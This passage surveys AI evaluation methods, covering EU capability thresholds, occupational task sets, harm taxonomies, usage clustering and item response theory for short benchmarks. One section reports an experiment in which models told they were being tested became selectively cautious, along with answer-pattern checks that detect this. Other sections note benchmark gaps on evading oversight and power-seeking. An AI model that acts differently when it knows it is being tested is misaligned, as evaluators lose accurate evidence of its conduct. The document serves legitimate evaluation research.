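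Models' scores may have a simpler structure than people's. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, cite earlier factor analyses that found only one to three dominant factors across many models and tests. They warn that these results depend on which models and tests exist at the time. If models differ mainly in size and training budget, their scores on all tests will rise and fall together, and separate abilities will look like one.

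Their study, an external report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts this pattern to practical use. The EU's AI Act singles out models whose capabilities match those of the most advanced ones, so somebody has to decide which models qualify. Hobbhahn and colleagues collected the scores of more than 30 models on four tests: MMLU-Pro (exam questions), GPQA-diamond (hard science questions), MATH-level-5 (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). After putting the scores on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum that captures the most variation between models:

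Score = 2.60P + 3.27G + 2.30M + 1.98H − 5.25

Here P, G, M and H are the model's results on the four tests, in the order just given, as fractions of 1.

A model has high-impact capabilities if it scores at least as well as a reference model that the regulator chooses. With GPT-4o as the reference, the threshold is 0.99. A model with 70%, 50%, 50% and 90% on the four tests would score 1.14 and qualify. If it scored 60% on HumanEval instead, its total would be 0.54 and it would not qualify.

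The proposal saves money by dropping weak models early. A model that scores below an illustrative threshold of 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further testing. Hobbhahn and colleagues also want to add small samples of agent tests, in which models use tools over many steps, and to update the tests and the threshold every six months. The updates are essential because in May 2025 they thought HumanEval might already be too easy to separate the best models.

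This method ranks models by general capability with little testing. It is a poor guide to what a particular model can do, because strength in one area offsets weakness in another and the four tests leave out most areas. Two models with the same score could differ greatly in their knowledge of virology, for example.

### Occupations and their tasks

Government statistics on occupations and wages give evaluators a principled way to sample occupations. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a team at OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it picked the occupations with the highest total wages among those done mostly on computers. To identify these, the team had GPT-4o label each O*NET task as digital or not, and an occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its work, weighted by importance and frequency.

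This produced 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all, and matched them to O*NET's descriptions to cover most of each occupation's work. Each task has a request, often with files attached, and a finished piece of work to compare with the model's. The average task takes a professional seven hours. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five per occupation.

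An evaluator can say fairly precisely what a GDPval score covers and omits. Patwardhan and colleagues left out manual work and tasks that depend on proprietary software, personal data or conversations with other people. The requests also contain all the necessary background, while real workers often have to find out what their client wants. In a separate experiment, models did worse when the team removed some of this background.

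The sample is also small. It covers 44 of the 831 occupations for which the team calculated wages, or about 5%. With 30 tasks per occupation, the margin of error on an occupation's success rate is about 18 percentage points either way. A separate figure for each occupation would mean very little if it were based on only the five public tasks. Selecting occupations by total wages tends to leave out small ones, such as microbiology, in which a capable model could do unusual harm.

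*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) presents an extension of GDPval called GDPWorks, whose 83 tasks add 36 occupations, including bioinformatics scientists and purchasing managers. A typical GDPWorks task comes with six reference files, compared with one in GDPval. The combined set covers 80 occupations, but because the added tasks are not a sample weighted by GDP, its average score has a less clear economic meaning than GDPval's.

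A list of occupations can also serve to measure tests that somebody else wrote. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared 43 benchmarks for AI agents, with 72,342 tasks in total, with the US labour market. GPT-5 assigned a sample of the tasks to O*NET's job families and work activities. Two people who checked 90 of these assignments agreed with the model about 90% of the time. Wang and colleagues define coverage as

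coverage = categories that at least one task touches / all categories

By this measure, the 43 benchmarks together cover 56.5% of work domains (13 of O*NET's 23 job families) and 85.4% of skills (35 of its 41 work activities). GDPval alone covers 47.8% of work domains (11 families) and 58.5% of skills (24 activities). The measure counts whole job families, so one task is enough to mark a family as covered. GAIA, a set of general research questions not designed around occupations, covers as many work domains as GDPval.

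The tasks are spread unevenly across the categories. Most fall under computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of US workers. Management, where 88% of the work is digital, accounts for 1.4% of the tasks, and legal work, which is 70% digital, accounts for 0.3%. The benchmarks concentrate on the skills of getting information and working with computers, and largely leave out dealing with other people. Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to convenience, since programming tasks are easy to specify and software can check the results.

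### Harms in laws, policies and standards

A model that does all of this work well could still help a customer commit fraud, so evaluators also need a list of harms. They can draw one from rules written by governments and companies. In *AIR-Bench 2024*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) extracted risk categories from 8 government regulations in the EU, the United States and China and 16 policies from AI companies. They arranged the risks in four levels of 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories, from broadest to most specific. At the most specific level, for example, they divided self-harm into suicide, cutting and eating disorders.

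Zeng and colleagues then compared three earlier safety benchmarks with the 45 categories at the third level. HarmBench covered 26% of them, HEx-PHI 51% and SALAD-Bench, which merges eight older collections, 71%. None of the three had a category for automated decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, even though regulations in all three jurisdictions address them.

For each of the 314 risks, language models drafted requests and people edited them to produce five to ten good ones. The team then added versions that used uncommon dialects or appealed to an authority. The finished test has 5,694 prompts, about 18 per risk. The fine divisions exposed weaknesses that broader categories would have hidden. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, usually refused to make automated decisions about people, but refused less often when the decision concerned eligibility for education.

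HELM Lite left safety testing to MLCommons, an industry group that chose fewer categories and more prompts. Its *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) defines 12 hazards, including violent crimes, hate, defamation and indiscriminate weapons. For most of the crime categories, a reply may describe the crime but must not enable, encourage or endorse it. Each hazard has 1,000 prompts in a confidential official set and another 1,000 in a practice set. Some prompts represent a naive user who asks directly, and others represent a slightly more knowing user who adds a cover story, such as claiming to be a safety researcher.

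AIR-Bench tests narrower risks than AILuminate, but measures each less precisely. A model that passes all 18 prompts for one AIR-Bench risk could still have a failure rate of up to 15%, by the formula for zero failures given earlier. The limit is higher if the model treats all versions of a request alike. If a model passed 1,000 independent AILuminate prompts, the limit would be 0.3%. But AILuminate's category of nonviolent crimes includes labour trafficking, arson, money laundering and hacking, and a low failure rate for the whole category could hide a high one for any of these.

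The lists also differ in what they count as harm. Under AIR-Bench's general scoring rule, a model gets full marks only for refusing, and detailed help scores zero even with an ethical disclaimer. AILuminate accepts medical or legal advice if it comes with a disclaimer, and its graders do not check whether the advice is accurate. A helpful answer about a drug dose that ends with "ask your pharmacist" could therefore fail AIR-Bench and pass AILuminate. AILuminate also lets users switch off the categories for specialised advice and sexual content where these are harmless.

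Companies also change their rules. OpenAI removed military uses from its list of prohibited activities in January 2024, and Zeng and colleagues found that newer versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused less than 10% of requests in that category. A test based only on the company's current policy would have dropped the category and missed the change.

Both benchmarks send the model a single message from someone who wants something harmful or is vulnerable to harm. They are poorly suited to finding a model that deceives an ordinary user, or one whose behaviour gets worse over a long conversation.

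Some of the risks that most concern the EU are of this second sort. The code of practice that accompanies the AI Act names four risks that developers must always assess: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), another external study for the Joint Research Centre, reviews the available tests. Vanschoren, one of AILuminate's chairs, considers cybersecurity testing quite mature but thinks tests for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage.

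The study argues that a model with modest general abilities may still be dangerous, for instance if it readily helps with cyberattacks. It therefore proposes classing a model as a systemic risk if it either is highly capable or does poorly on safety tests. To limit the cost, every model would first go through a cheap capability screen and some efficient tests for manipulation and loss of control. Only the more capable models, and those intended for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis, would go through the full set of safety tests. The initial screen is the weak point because it relies on the tests that Vanschoren describes as least developed.

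### Conversations people already have with models

Evaluators can also build a list from what users actually do. The obstacles are privacy and volume, since nobody can read millions of private conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic has its assistant, Claude, do the reading:

1. Claude summarises each conversation, for instance by stating the task, and leaves out private details.
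2. A program converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and groups neighbouring summaries into clusters.
3. Claude reads samples from each cluster and writes a title and description.
4. The system arranges thousands of clusters under a few dozen broad headings.
5. Analysts browse the result as a map, which they can colour by language, by the share of refusals or by other features.

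Clio discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any cluster whose description still contains private information. *CLIOPATRA*, a 2026 paper on extracting private information from such summaries, examines how well these protections work. In a trial on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

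In a million conversations from Claude's consumer versions, the largest category was web and mobile app development, which made up more than 10%. Smaller clusters included interpreting dreams and running games of Dungeons & Dragons, which an evaluator would be unlikely to find in a list of occupations. Evaluators can also use counts like these to weight test results by real use.

Clio has also uncovered misuse that tests of single prompts would miss. One large cluster came from many accounts that all asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No individual conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam operation, and the company removed them.

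A list of this kind is weakest on rare events. If Clio drops clusters with fewer than 50 conversations, for example, a use that occurs less than once in 20,000 conversations will be missing from the results for a sample of a million. Anthropic turns off the size limit for safety investigations, but Tamkin and colleagues say the method cannot identify an isolated case of extreme misuse. Their published figures also leave out business customers, who may use the model differently.

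Data on observed use also reflects what earlier models could do. People tend to stop asking for things that a model does badly, so the data understates demand for abilities that the next model may have. When Anthropic released a version of Claude in October 2024 that could operate a computer, it ran Clio on the new conversations because it could not foresee every risk. The results were useful for improving the safeguards but came too late to inform the decision to release.

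### How existing questions match the EU's categories

Developers often report results on well-known benchmarks as evidence about their models. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (*Bench-2-CoP*, 2025) asked how much of the EU's list such benchmarks cover. They took 13 capabilities and 9 propensities from the code of practice and reviewed the public documents of five leading developers. They chose five benchmarks that these companies used and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam, for a total of 194,955 questions.

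Experts labelled 597 of the questions with every category each question tested. Prandi and colleagues compared three models' labels with the experts' and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash to label the rest. Its agreement with the experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. The table gives the largest and smallest categories. The average shares weight the six benchmarks equally. They add up to more than 100% because a question can have several labels.

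| Category | Questions | Average share |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Tendency to use capabilities harmfully | 1,857 | 12.4% |
| Processing images, sound and other media | 9,502 | 7.9% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 0.02% |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 | 0.004% |
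| Power-seeking and harmful resistance | 15 | 0.10% |
| Reasoning about itself | 11 | 0.23% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0.002% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
| Automated AI research | 0 | 0% |
| Collusion or conflict with other AI systems (two categories) | 0 | 0% |

The large numbers are less reliable than the small ones. More than four-fifths of the hallucination questions come from MMLU. The judge counted its ordinary exam questions as hallucination questions because a wrong answer is a false statement. MMLU's actual test has about 14,000 questions, but the study's figure of 115,700 matches the full download, which includes some 100,000 practice questions. Most of the questions about images and other media contain only text, such as a description of a diagram.

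The share for harmful use also looks doubtful. Nearly all of it comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. The judge labelled 1,852 of the exam's 2,500 questions as testing harmful use and the same number as testing hallucination, which suggests that it applied the labels in bulk. Only 30 of the questions that the experts labelled came from this exam.

Prandi and colleagues also grouped the categories under the EU's four main risks. They put the benchmarks' coverage of harmful manipulation at 88.2%, but this figure includes the hallucination questions, so a question about the date of a battle can count as a test of manipulation. Coverage of loss of control is 0.4%, or 844 questions. Of these, 813 concern misalignment with human values, mostly exam questions about ethical theories, and only 31 concern other parts of the category.

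The empty categories are more convincing, because a judge this lenient would probably have found relevant questions if there were many. But they show a gap only in the six popular benchmarks studied. Prandi and colleagues excluded programming and mathematics benchmarks, and they acknowledge that developers also commission specialised, often confidential, tests from groups such as METR and Apollo Research.

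### Combining lists without testing every combination

Failures often depend on a combination of circumstances, so a programme may need to use several lists at once. Suppose an evaluator wants to cover 10 abilities, 20 occupations, 12 harms, 10 languages and 3 levels of tool access (none, web search and full control of a computer). Testing every combination once would take 10 × 20 × 12 × 10 × 3 = 72,000 tests.

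Software testers have a similar problem with browsers, operating systems and settings. They often use a pairwise design, a set of tests in which every pair of values from different lists occurs at least once. In the example there are 1,136 such pairs, such as nurse with fraud, or Swahili with web search. Each test has five values, so it covers ten pairs. But only one of those pairs combines an occupation with a harm, and there are 20 × 12 = 240 such combinations, so the design needs at least 240 tests.

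In this case, 240 is also enough. The evaluator numbers the occupations from 0 to 19, the harms from 0 to 11 and the other lists from 0, then tests every occupation once with every harm. Simple arithmetic fills in the rest:

- The ability is the last digit of occupation + harm.
- The language is the last digit of occupation + 3 × harm, with 1 added first for occupations 10 to 19.
- The level of tool access is the remainder when occupation + harm is divided by 3.

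For instance, the test that combines occupation 7 with harm 5 also uses ability 2, language 2 and tool level 0. Every pair of values now appears in at least one test, and the number of tests is one three-hundredth of the original.

Using so few tests leaves out most larger combinations. There are 10,940 ways to choose three values from different lists, and 240 tests can cover at most 2,400 of them, or 22%. Each pair of occupation and harm appears in only one of the ten languages. If a model helps with fraud only when a user who claims to be an accountant asks in Swahili, the tests have a nine in ten chance of missing that combination. Covering every combination of three would take at least 2,400 tests.

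Software testers can often accept this. Richard Kuhn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that most of the software failures they studied depended on only one or two settings. It is much less certain that language models fail in the same way, particularly when attackers combine an unusual language, a false identity and a misleading context.

Models are also less predictable than most software. A faulty combination of browser and operating system usually fails every time, but a model may fail only once in fifty attempts. If a model passes a test once, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate for that test is still 95%. Getting the limit below 5% takes 59 passes in a row, so the 240 tests would require 14,160 runs. Those runs would still use only one wording for each combination.

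When a test fails, the evaluator does not yet know which of its five values, or which combination of them, caused the failure. To find out, they have to run more tests, changing one value at a time. A pairwise design is therefore most useful as a first sweep. The evaluator can then add more tests similar to any that failed, and cover larger combinations for the few most serious harms.

### Harms that nobody listed

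No test design can include a value that is missing from every list. This problem especially affects lists of harms, because people tend to write rules about problems they have already seen or imagined. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes this point about AIR-Bench. Zeng and colleagues plan to update the benchmark's categories as laws and policies change, but it does not specify what risks might emerge outside the institutions that write them. Vanschoren likewise warns that fixed benchmarks may miss unforeseen harms from advanced capabilities, and recommends open-ended attacks by human experts and monitoring after release.

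The usual reply is that a list at least makes gaps visible, which is largely right. Without categories, a set of 194,955 questions looks thorough, and only a comparison with the EU's list revealed that none of them tested whether a model evades human oversight. Zeng and colleagues could likewise identify the missing category for automated decisions only because they had a longer list to compare with.

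But comparing lists cannot reveal a harm that all of them omit. A list can also make a gap harder to see if evaluators fill a category with weak questions. For example, the 813 questions on misalignment seem like a reasonable number, but most of them are about moral philosophy.

Evaluators therefore have reason to spend part of their budget searching without fixed categories, and to add what they find to the list. One possible addition, based on Anthropic's spam case, is requests that are harmless individually but harmful when hundreds of accounts send them together.

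## Measuring the same thing with fewer test questions

Each harm, language or level of tool access that evaluators add to a programme needs its own test items, and budgets rarely grow to match. Evaluators can free up money for new items by shortening existing tests. Nearly every model passes very easy items and fails very hard ones, so those items show little about how models differ. If evaluators knew which items were informative, they could run a few dozen and estimate the score on thousands.

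### How much one item reveals

Researchers developed item response theory (IRT) for exams and psychological tests. In its two-parameter version, the probability that a model passes an item is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is the item's discrimination. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing, and the discrimination determines how steeply that chance rises as ability increases. "Ability" means only what the benchmark rewards. On a test of harmful requests, for example, it is the tendency to refuse.

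To fit the formula, evaluators need a table showing which items each of many models passed. Software then looks for the values of θ, a and b that best match the table. By convention, the average model has an ability of about 0, and most models fall between −3 and 3.

The Fisher information of an item measures how precisely a response to it locates θ:

I = a²P(1 − P).

For an item with a = 2 and b = 0, a model with θ = 0 has P = 0.5, and the information is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. For a model with θ = 2 on the same item, P is 0.982 and the information is 4 × 0.982 × 0.018, or about 0.07. The stronger model was almost certain to pass, so an evaluator learns little from seeing it pass.

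Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. A standard error of 0.3 requires total information of about 11. Twelve items like this one would be enough for the average model, but the stronger model would need nearly 160. Discrimination matters even more because the formula squares it. An item with a = 0.5 provides at most 0.06 information, so it takes 16 of them to replace one good item.

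### Choosing each item from the previous answers

An adaptive test uses these quantities to give each model the items that suit it:

1. Start with a guess about the model's ability, usually θ = 0.
2. Find the unused item with the most information at the current estimate.
3. Run the item and record whether the model passes.
4. Estimate θ again from all the answers so far, and calculate the standard error.
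5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out or the standard error is small enough.

Suppose every item has a discrimination of 2, and the evaluator assumes beforehand that abilities follow a bell curve around 0. The first item has a difficulty of 0, and the model passes it. The estimate rises to 0.52, so the next item has a difficulty of about 0.5. The model fails it, and the estimate drops to 0.16. Later answers tend to move the estimate less and less.

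In such a test, a strong model and a weak one may each pass about half of their items because the strong model gets harder ones. Evaluators therefore compare the models' θ values instead of their pass rates.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, using results from more than 3,000 models. It picks each item at random from the five most informative, to avoid relying too heavily on one type of question, and runs at least 30 items before stopping. It needed 30 to 89 items per benchmark. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, 41 items gave ability estimates that differed by an average of 0.157 from those based on all 5,600.

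### From fixed short tests to Fluid Benchmarking

The first well-known short versions of language-model benchmarks gave every model the same questions. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) showed that 100 selected questions were enough to estimate a model's score on the 14,000 in MMLU. According to *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026), the method groups questions with similar IRT parameters, takes one representative from each group and weights it by the size of the group. It then combines this weighted score with IRT predictions for the unanswered questions. Another method, metabench, divides the range of abilities into bands and selects the most informative question for each.

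Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues replaced the fixed list with an adaptive test in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025). They fitted IRT models to the results of 102 language models, then tested six others at dozens of points during their training. Adaptive tests suit this use because a model in training may start out barely better than guessing and become quite capable. The table compares their method with random selection. Rank error measures how badly a model's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank on another test of the same ability. Fluctuation measures how much scores jump between successive points in training.

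| Method | Rank error, 10 items | Rank error, 500 items | Fluctuation, 10 items | Fluctuation, 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, share correct | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Random items, IRT ability | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive items, IRT ability | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

With ten items, IRT scoring and adaptive selection each reduce both kinds of error. With 500 items, adaptive selection makes almost no difference to the ranks but still halves the fluctuation. In the same experiments, the 100 items from tinyBenchmarks produced more fluctuation (30.5) than 100 randomly chosen items (19.8).

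Adaptive selection also avoids many faulty questions. A random set of 100 MMLU items contained an average of 0.75 items with a wrong answer key, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set. Strong models tend to be marked wrong on such items, which makes the items poor at separating strong models from weak ones.

The main weakness is that item parameters go out of date. Items that no model in the original table could solve all receive the same maximum difficulty. A better model soon reaches these items, and the test cannot rank them by difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend refitting the parameters regularly.

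### Ten items for a safety benchmark

Two groups applied these methods to safety tests in 2026. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed 192 models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 items. Two of its authors are from the UK AI Security Institute. Most of the benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests. Others test truthfulness or over-refusal, which is refusing harmless requests that look dangerous.

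A sample of 192 models is small for calibrating test items, since exam boards can use thousands of people. When the team split the models into two halves on the AdvBench benchmark, the 25 items that seemed most discriminating in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other. Adding assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 68%.

The team then chose items using three-quarters of the models and tested them on the remaining quarter. About ten adaptive items were enough to estimate scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench (another test of refusals) and OR-Bench-Hard (a test of over-refusal). This cut the number of items by 97–99%, and the resulting rankings correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 with those from the full tests.

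Much of this reduction in test length is possible without IRT, by choosing items at random. The adaptive tests had 18–34% less error than ten random items, but the advantage shrank to 4–21% at 25 items. At 50, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks, and 50 items is still less than 4% of the 1,318 in OR-Bench-Hard. The advantage of adaptive selection lasted longer on a combined score for all eight benchmarks, where it took about 55 random items to match 25 adaptive ones.

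Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, aimed to preserve the ranking of models on six benchmarks with a rank correlation of at least 0.90. On AIR-Bench 2024, six adaptively chosen items out of 5,694 achieved 0.91, a 99.9% reduction in items. Six random items achieved 0.73, though random selection did as well as adaptive selection by about 50 items. On the other benchmarks where adaptive selection reached the target and beat random selection, it reduced the number of items by 80–95%. A fixed set chosen with item response theory reduced it by nearly as much.

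On HarmBench, 17 random items did slightly better than 17 adaptive ones (0.92 against 0.90). Adaptive selection did worse on SafetyBench, a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions, reaching only 0.82 after 3,000 items, while random selection passed 0.90 with about 556. The SafetyBench item parameters came from only 19 models, which may partly explain this, although a biology test with equally few models did reach the target.

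IRT can also help detect when a model is behaving abnormally. A model that fails easy items but passes hard ones has an improbable pattern of answers, even if its total score looks ordinary. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being tested and should be as cautious as possible, on either all items or only some. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of normal models, checking the pattern of answers caught at least 90% of the runs with selective caution, but only 35% of those with uniform caution. Comparing each model's ability with an earlier estimate, using 40 items, caught most of the others. The team has not shown that this would work on a model trained to avoid detection.

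### Why random items are hard to beat

*Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods of shortening 70 benchmarks to between 2% and 50% of their items. On the 44 text benchmarks, the estimates from tinyBenchmarks were off by an average of 3.65 percentage points, and those from random items by 3.47. Random selection was also slightly better on the multimodal and agent benchmarks.

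Random selection usually works well but occasionally fails badly. Models tend to fail the same items, so if a random subset happens to be too easy, nearly every model's score rises together. Ling and colleagues calculate the typical size of this common shift as

s = cσ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M), with c = √((N − k)/(k(N − 1))).

N is the number of items in the benchmark, k is the number kept, M is the number of models, σ is the spread of a model's item scores and ρ is the average correlation between models. Suppose an evaluator keeps 100 of 1,000 items at random and tests 50 models that each pass about half, so that σ is 0.5. If ρ is 0.4, then s, the standard deviation of the shift in the models' average score, is about 3 percentage points, and about one draw in 20 will shift the average by more than 6. If the models failed independently, s would be only 0.7 points. Testing more models barely reduces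 s, because the models tend to fail the same items.

When a small sample of questions shifts every model's score by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change. This helps explain why short tests often rank models well, but it is also a reason to distrust an absolute pass rate from a single small sample. Ling and colleagues reduce the problem by drawing many random subsets and running a few cheap models on a larger pool of questions. They keep the subset on which those models' scores are closest to their scores on the pool. This lowered the average error on text benchmarks to 2.92 points and made large errors rarer.

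*Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) found that selecting items by Fisher information can be worse than choosing them at random. The study used 12 models and 29,309 items. It scored each selection by how closely its ranking of the models matched the ranking from all items, where 1 means the same order. The 200 items with the highest information scored 0.53. A version that allowed for uncertainty about each item's difficulty scored 0.77, and random items scored between 0.86 and 0.88. Neither method reliably beat random selection across the sizes tested.

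One likely cause is that these fixed sets used information at a single level of ability. Like the item above, an item that is ideal for an average model may be nearly useless for a strong one. An adaptive test largely avoids this problem. Mandujano Reyes also points out that the reference ranking came from the same fitted model as the item parameters, which made the ranking unusually easy for random items to recover.

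The same study could confidently distinguish the models in only 2 of the 66 pairs. This is surprising because, with so many items, the sampling error of a model's accuracy should be only about 0.3 percentage points. The wide margins of error probably come more from the study's method of estimating uncertainty than from a lack of data.

Bowyer and colleagues provide evidence for informed selection. They choose items that predict the total score without duplicating one another, then use regression to estimate the full score. When given results from 30 earlier models, this method beat both random selection and tinyBenchmarks on tests with right-or-wrong answers. But they advise against using it on models much stronger or weaker than the earlier ones, because such models may pass or fail every selected item. This is usually a problem for testing new frontier models, which tend to be much stronger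 than earlier ones.

### Items that change in translation

An evaluator may want to calibrate a test in English and reuse the item parameters in other languages. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, 2026) checked whether this works by running about 100 open models on school mathematics problems in 11 languages and a sample of MMLU in 7, then fitting IRT separately in each language.

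The order of items by difficulty was moderately stable across languages. On a scale from 0 (no agreement between languages) to 1 (the same order in all of them), difficulty scored 0.53 for the mathematics problems under the two-parameter model, while discrimination scored only 0.19. The low agreement on discrimination is a problem for Fisher information, which depends on the square of the discrimination.

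Some languages are harder for models overall, so Dhar and colleagues adjusted for that before comparing individual questions. After the adjustment, 48% of the mathematics problems and 32% of the MMLU questions were still significantly easier or harder than in English. The average change was equivalent to about 22 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer. In Swahili, 69% of the MMLU questions changed in difficulty.

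If a question becomes harder in translation but the formula still uses its English difficulty, a failure counts too heavily against the model. An adaptive test may make this worse because its estimate depends on only a handful of questions. For MMLU, question sets chosen by difficulty alone in one language preserved model rankings in another with a correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.78 for sets chosen with the two-parameter formula. Evaluators can reduce this error by using the difficulty-only formula and checking individual translations.

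### What correlated benchmarks mean for coverage

Whole benchmarks can duplicate one another, as items can. Ren, Basart and colleagues (*Safetywashing*, 2024) asked how many safety benchmarks mainly measure general ability. They combined the results of 46 models on 14 capability benchmarks into one score per model. Like Hobbhahn and colleagues, they used the weighted sum that captured the most variation between models. This score accounted for 71% of the variation among chat models and 72% among base models, which have had no training to follow instructions. It had a correlation of 0.96 with the computing power used in training.

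Ren and colleagues then compared the general score with results on safety benchmarks. In the table, a positive number means more capable chat models appeared safer.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.83 |
| ETHICS | Moral judgement | 0.80 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding power-seeking in text games | 0.46 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
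| HarmBench, direct requests | Refusing harmful requests | −0.37 to 0.24, by category |
| Sycophancy test | Not flattering or simply agreeing with the user | −0.73 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for bioweapons | −0.87 |

A developer could therefore train a larger model, report a better TruthfulQA score and call it progress on safety, the practice criticised in the paper's title. The strong negative result for WMDP is unsurprising because biological knowledge counts as a danger on this benchmark. Ren and colleagues still consider it worth measuring as evidence of how a risk grows with capability. They want researchers to focus on safety problems that greater capability alone will not solve.

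Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability on all eight safety benchmarks and applied factor analysis to the results for 134 models. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two 69% and three 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Some of their statistical checks supported using two factors instead, so the exact number is uncertain, but a single safety score leaves out much of the variation.

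Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which test whether models refuse harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether they answer harmless ones, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. If most tests in a collection reward refusal, a model can raise its average by refusing more of everything, including harmless medical questions.

These opposing scores also make the average hard to estimate from a short test. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score, so that over-refusal raised a model's average, the rank correlation for 25 random items rose from 0.65 to 0.82. No item-selection method they tried improved the correlation for the original average by as much. But the new average measures strictness, and few evaluators would want to reward needless refusals. The team recommends reporting the separate abilities and justifying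 the weights in any combined score.

Eight benchmarks may provide only two or three distinct kinds of information about how models differ. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench have a correlation of 0.89, so testers who already run one would usually learn more by adding a test of something else than by adding the other.

A high correlation between two tests doesn't prove that one can replace the other. Two benchmarks can rank models identically even if the models pass 99% of the items in one and 60% in the other. A developer can also break the correlation by training a model on the kind of requests that appear in only one benchmark.

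### Spending what a shorter test saves

The savings depend on whether the evaluator has to do the calibration. Running 192 models on all 438 items of SORRY-Bench takes about 84,000 responses. Each later model that takes only ten items saves 428 responses, so the evaluator would have to test nearly 200 more models to make up for the calibration. For benchmarks with public results for each item, much of this work is already done. Short tests are therefore most attractive for popular benchmarks and for developers who want to test a model repeatedly during training.

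The money saved can pay for tests in other languages, tests with longer conversations, or tests of harms that the programme has tested too little. A shortened benchmark cannot add any of these, because all its items come from the original. For example, if HarmBench contains no long conversations, a ten-item version of it won't contain any either.

A short test can also lose some of the full benchmark's coverage. AIR-Bench covers 314 risks, and six prompts can test at most six of them. The ranking of models may stay the same, but the short test would probably miss a finding such as Gemini 1.5 Pro's greater tendency to make automated decisions about education. Rare failures are even easier to miss with so few prompts.

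Selecting items to rank models can even make such failures harder to find. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped 188 items because they had no valid scores or because every model got the same result. An item that every model passes doesn't help rank them, but a later model could be the first to fail it. Evaluators who use a short test to track general progress therefore need to keep the full set of items for the most serious harms and run it at least before each release.

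## Predicting performance on tasks that were never tested

A short test can replace a long one, but both cover the same tasks. Item response theory has a similar limit: it can predict a model's result on an item the model hasn't answered only if other models have answered that item. To predict success on a task that nobody has turned into a test, an evaluator needs a way to relate it to tasks that have been tested.

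One proposal is to describe tasks and models in terms of the same abilities. Raters judge how much of each ability a task demands, test results show how much of each a model has, and comparing the two gives a prediction of the model's performance on the task. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues describe the most developed version, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (2026; preprint 2025).

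### Rating what an item demands

ADeLe has 18 rubrics, which are written guides for rating an item's demands from 0 (none) to 5 or more. Eleven cover general abilities, such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds. Five cover areas of knowledge, from everyday life to the natural sciences.

The last two, atypicality and volume, describe what makes an item harder without requiring more ability. Atypicality is how unlikely it is that something similar appeared in the model's training data. Volume is the amount of work in the item. A model that gets 95% of simple additions right will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time. ADeLe also records a nineteenth number, unguessability, which is the chance that a guess will be wrong. For a question with four options, it is 75%.

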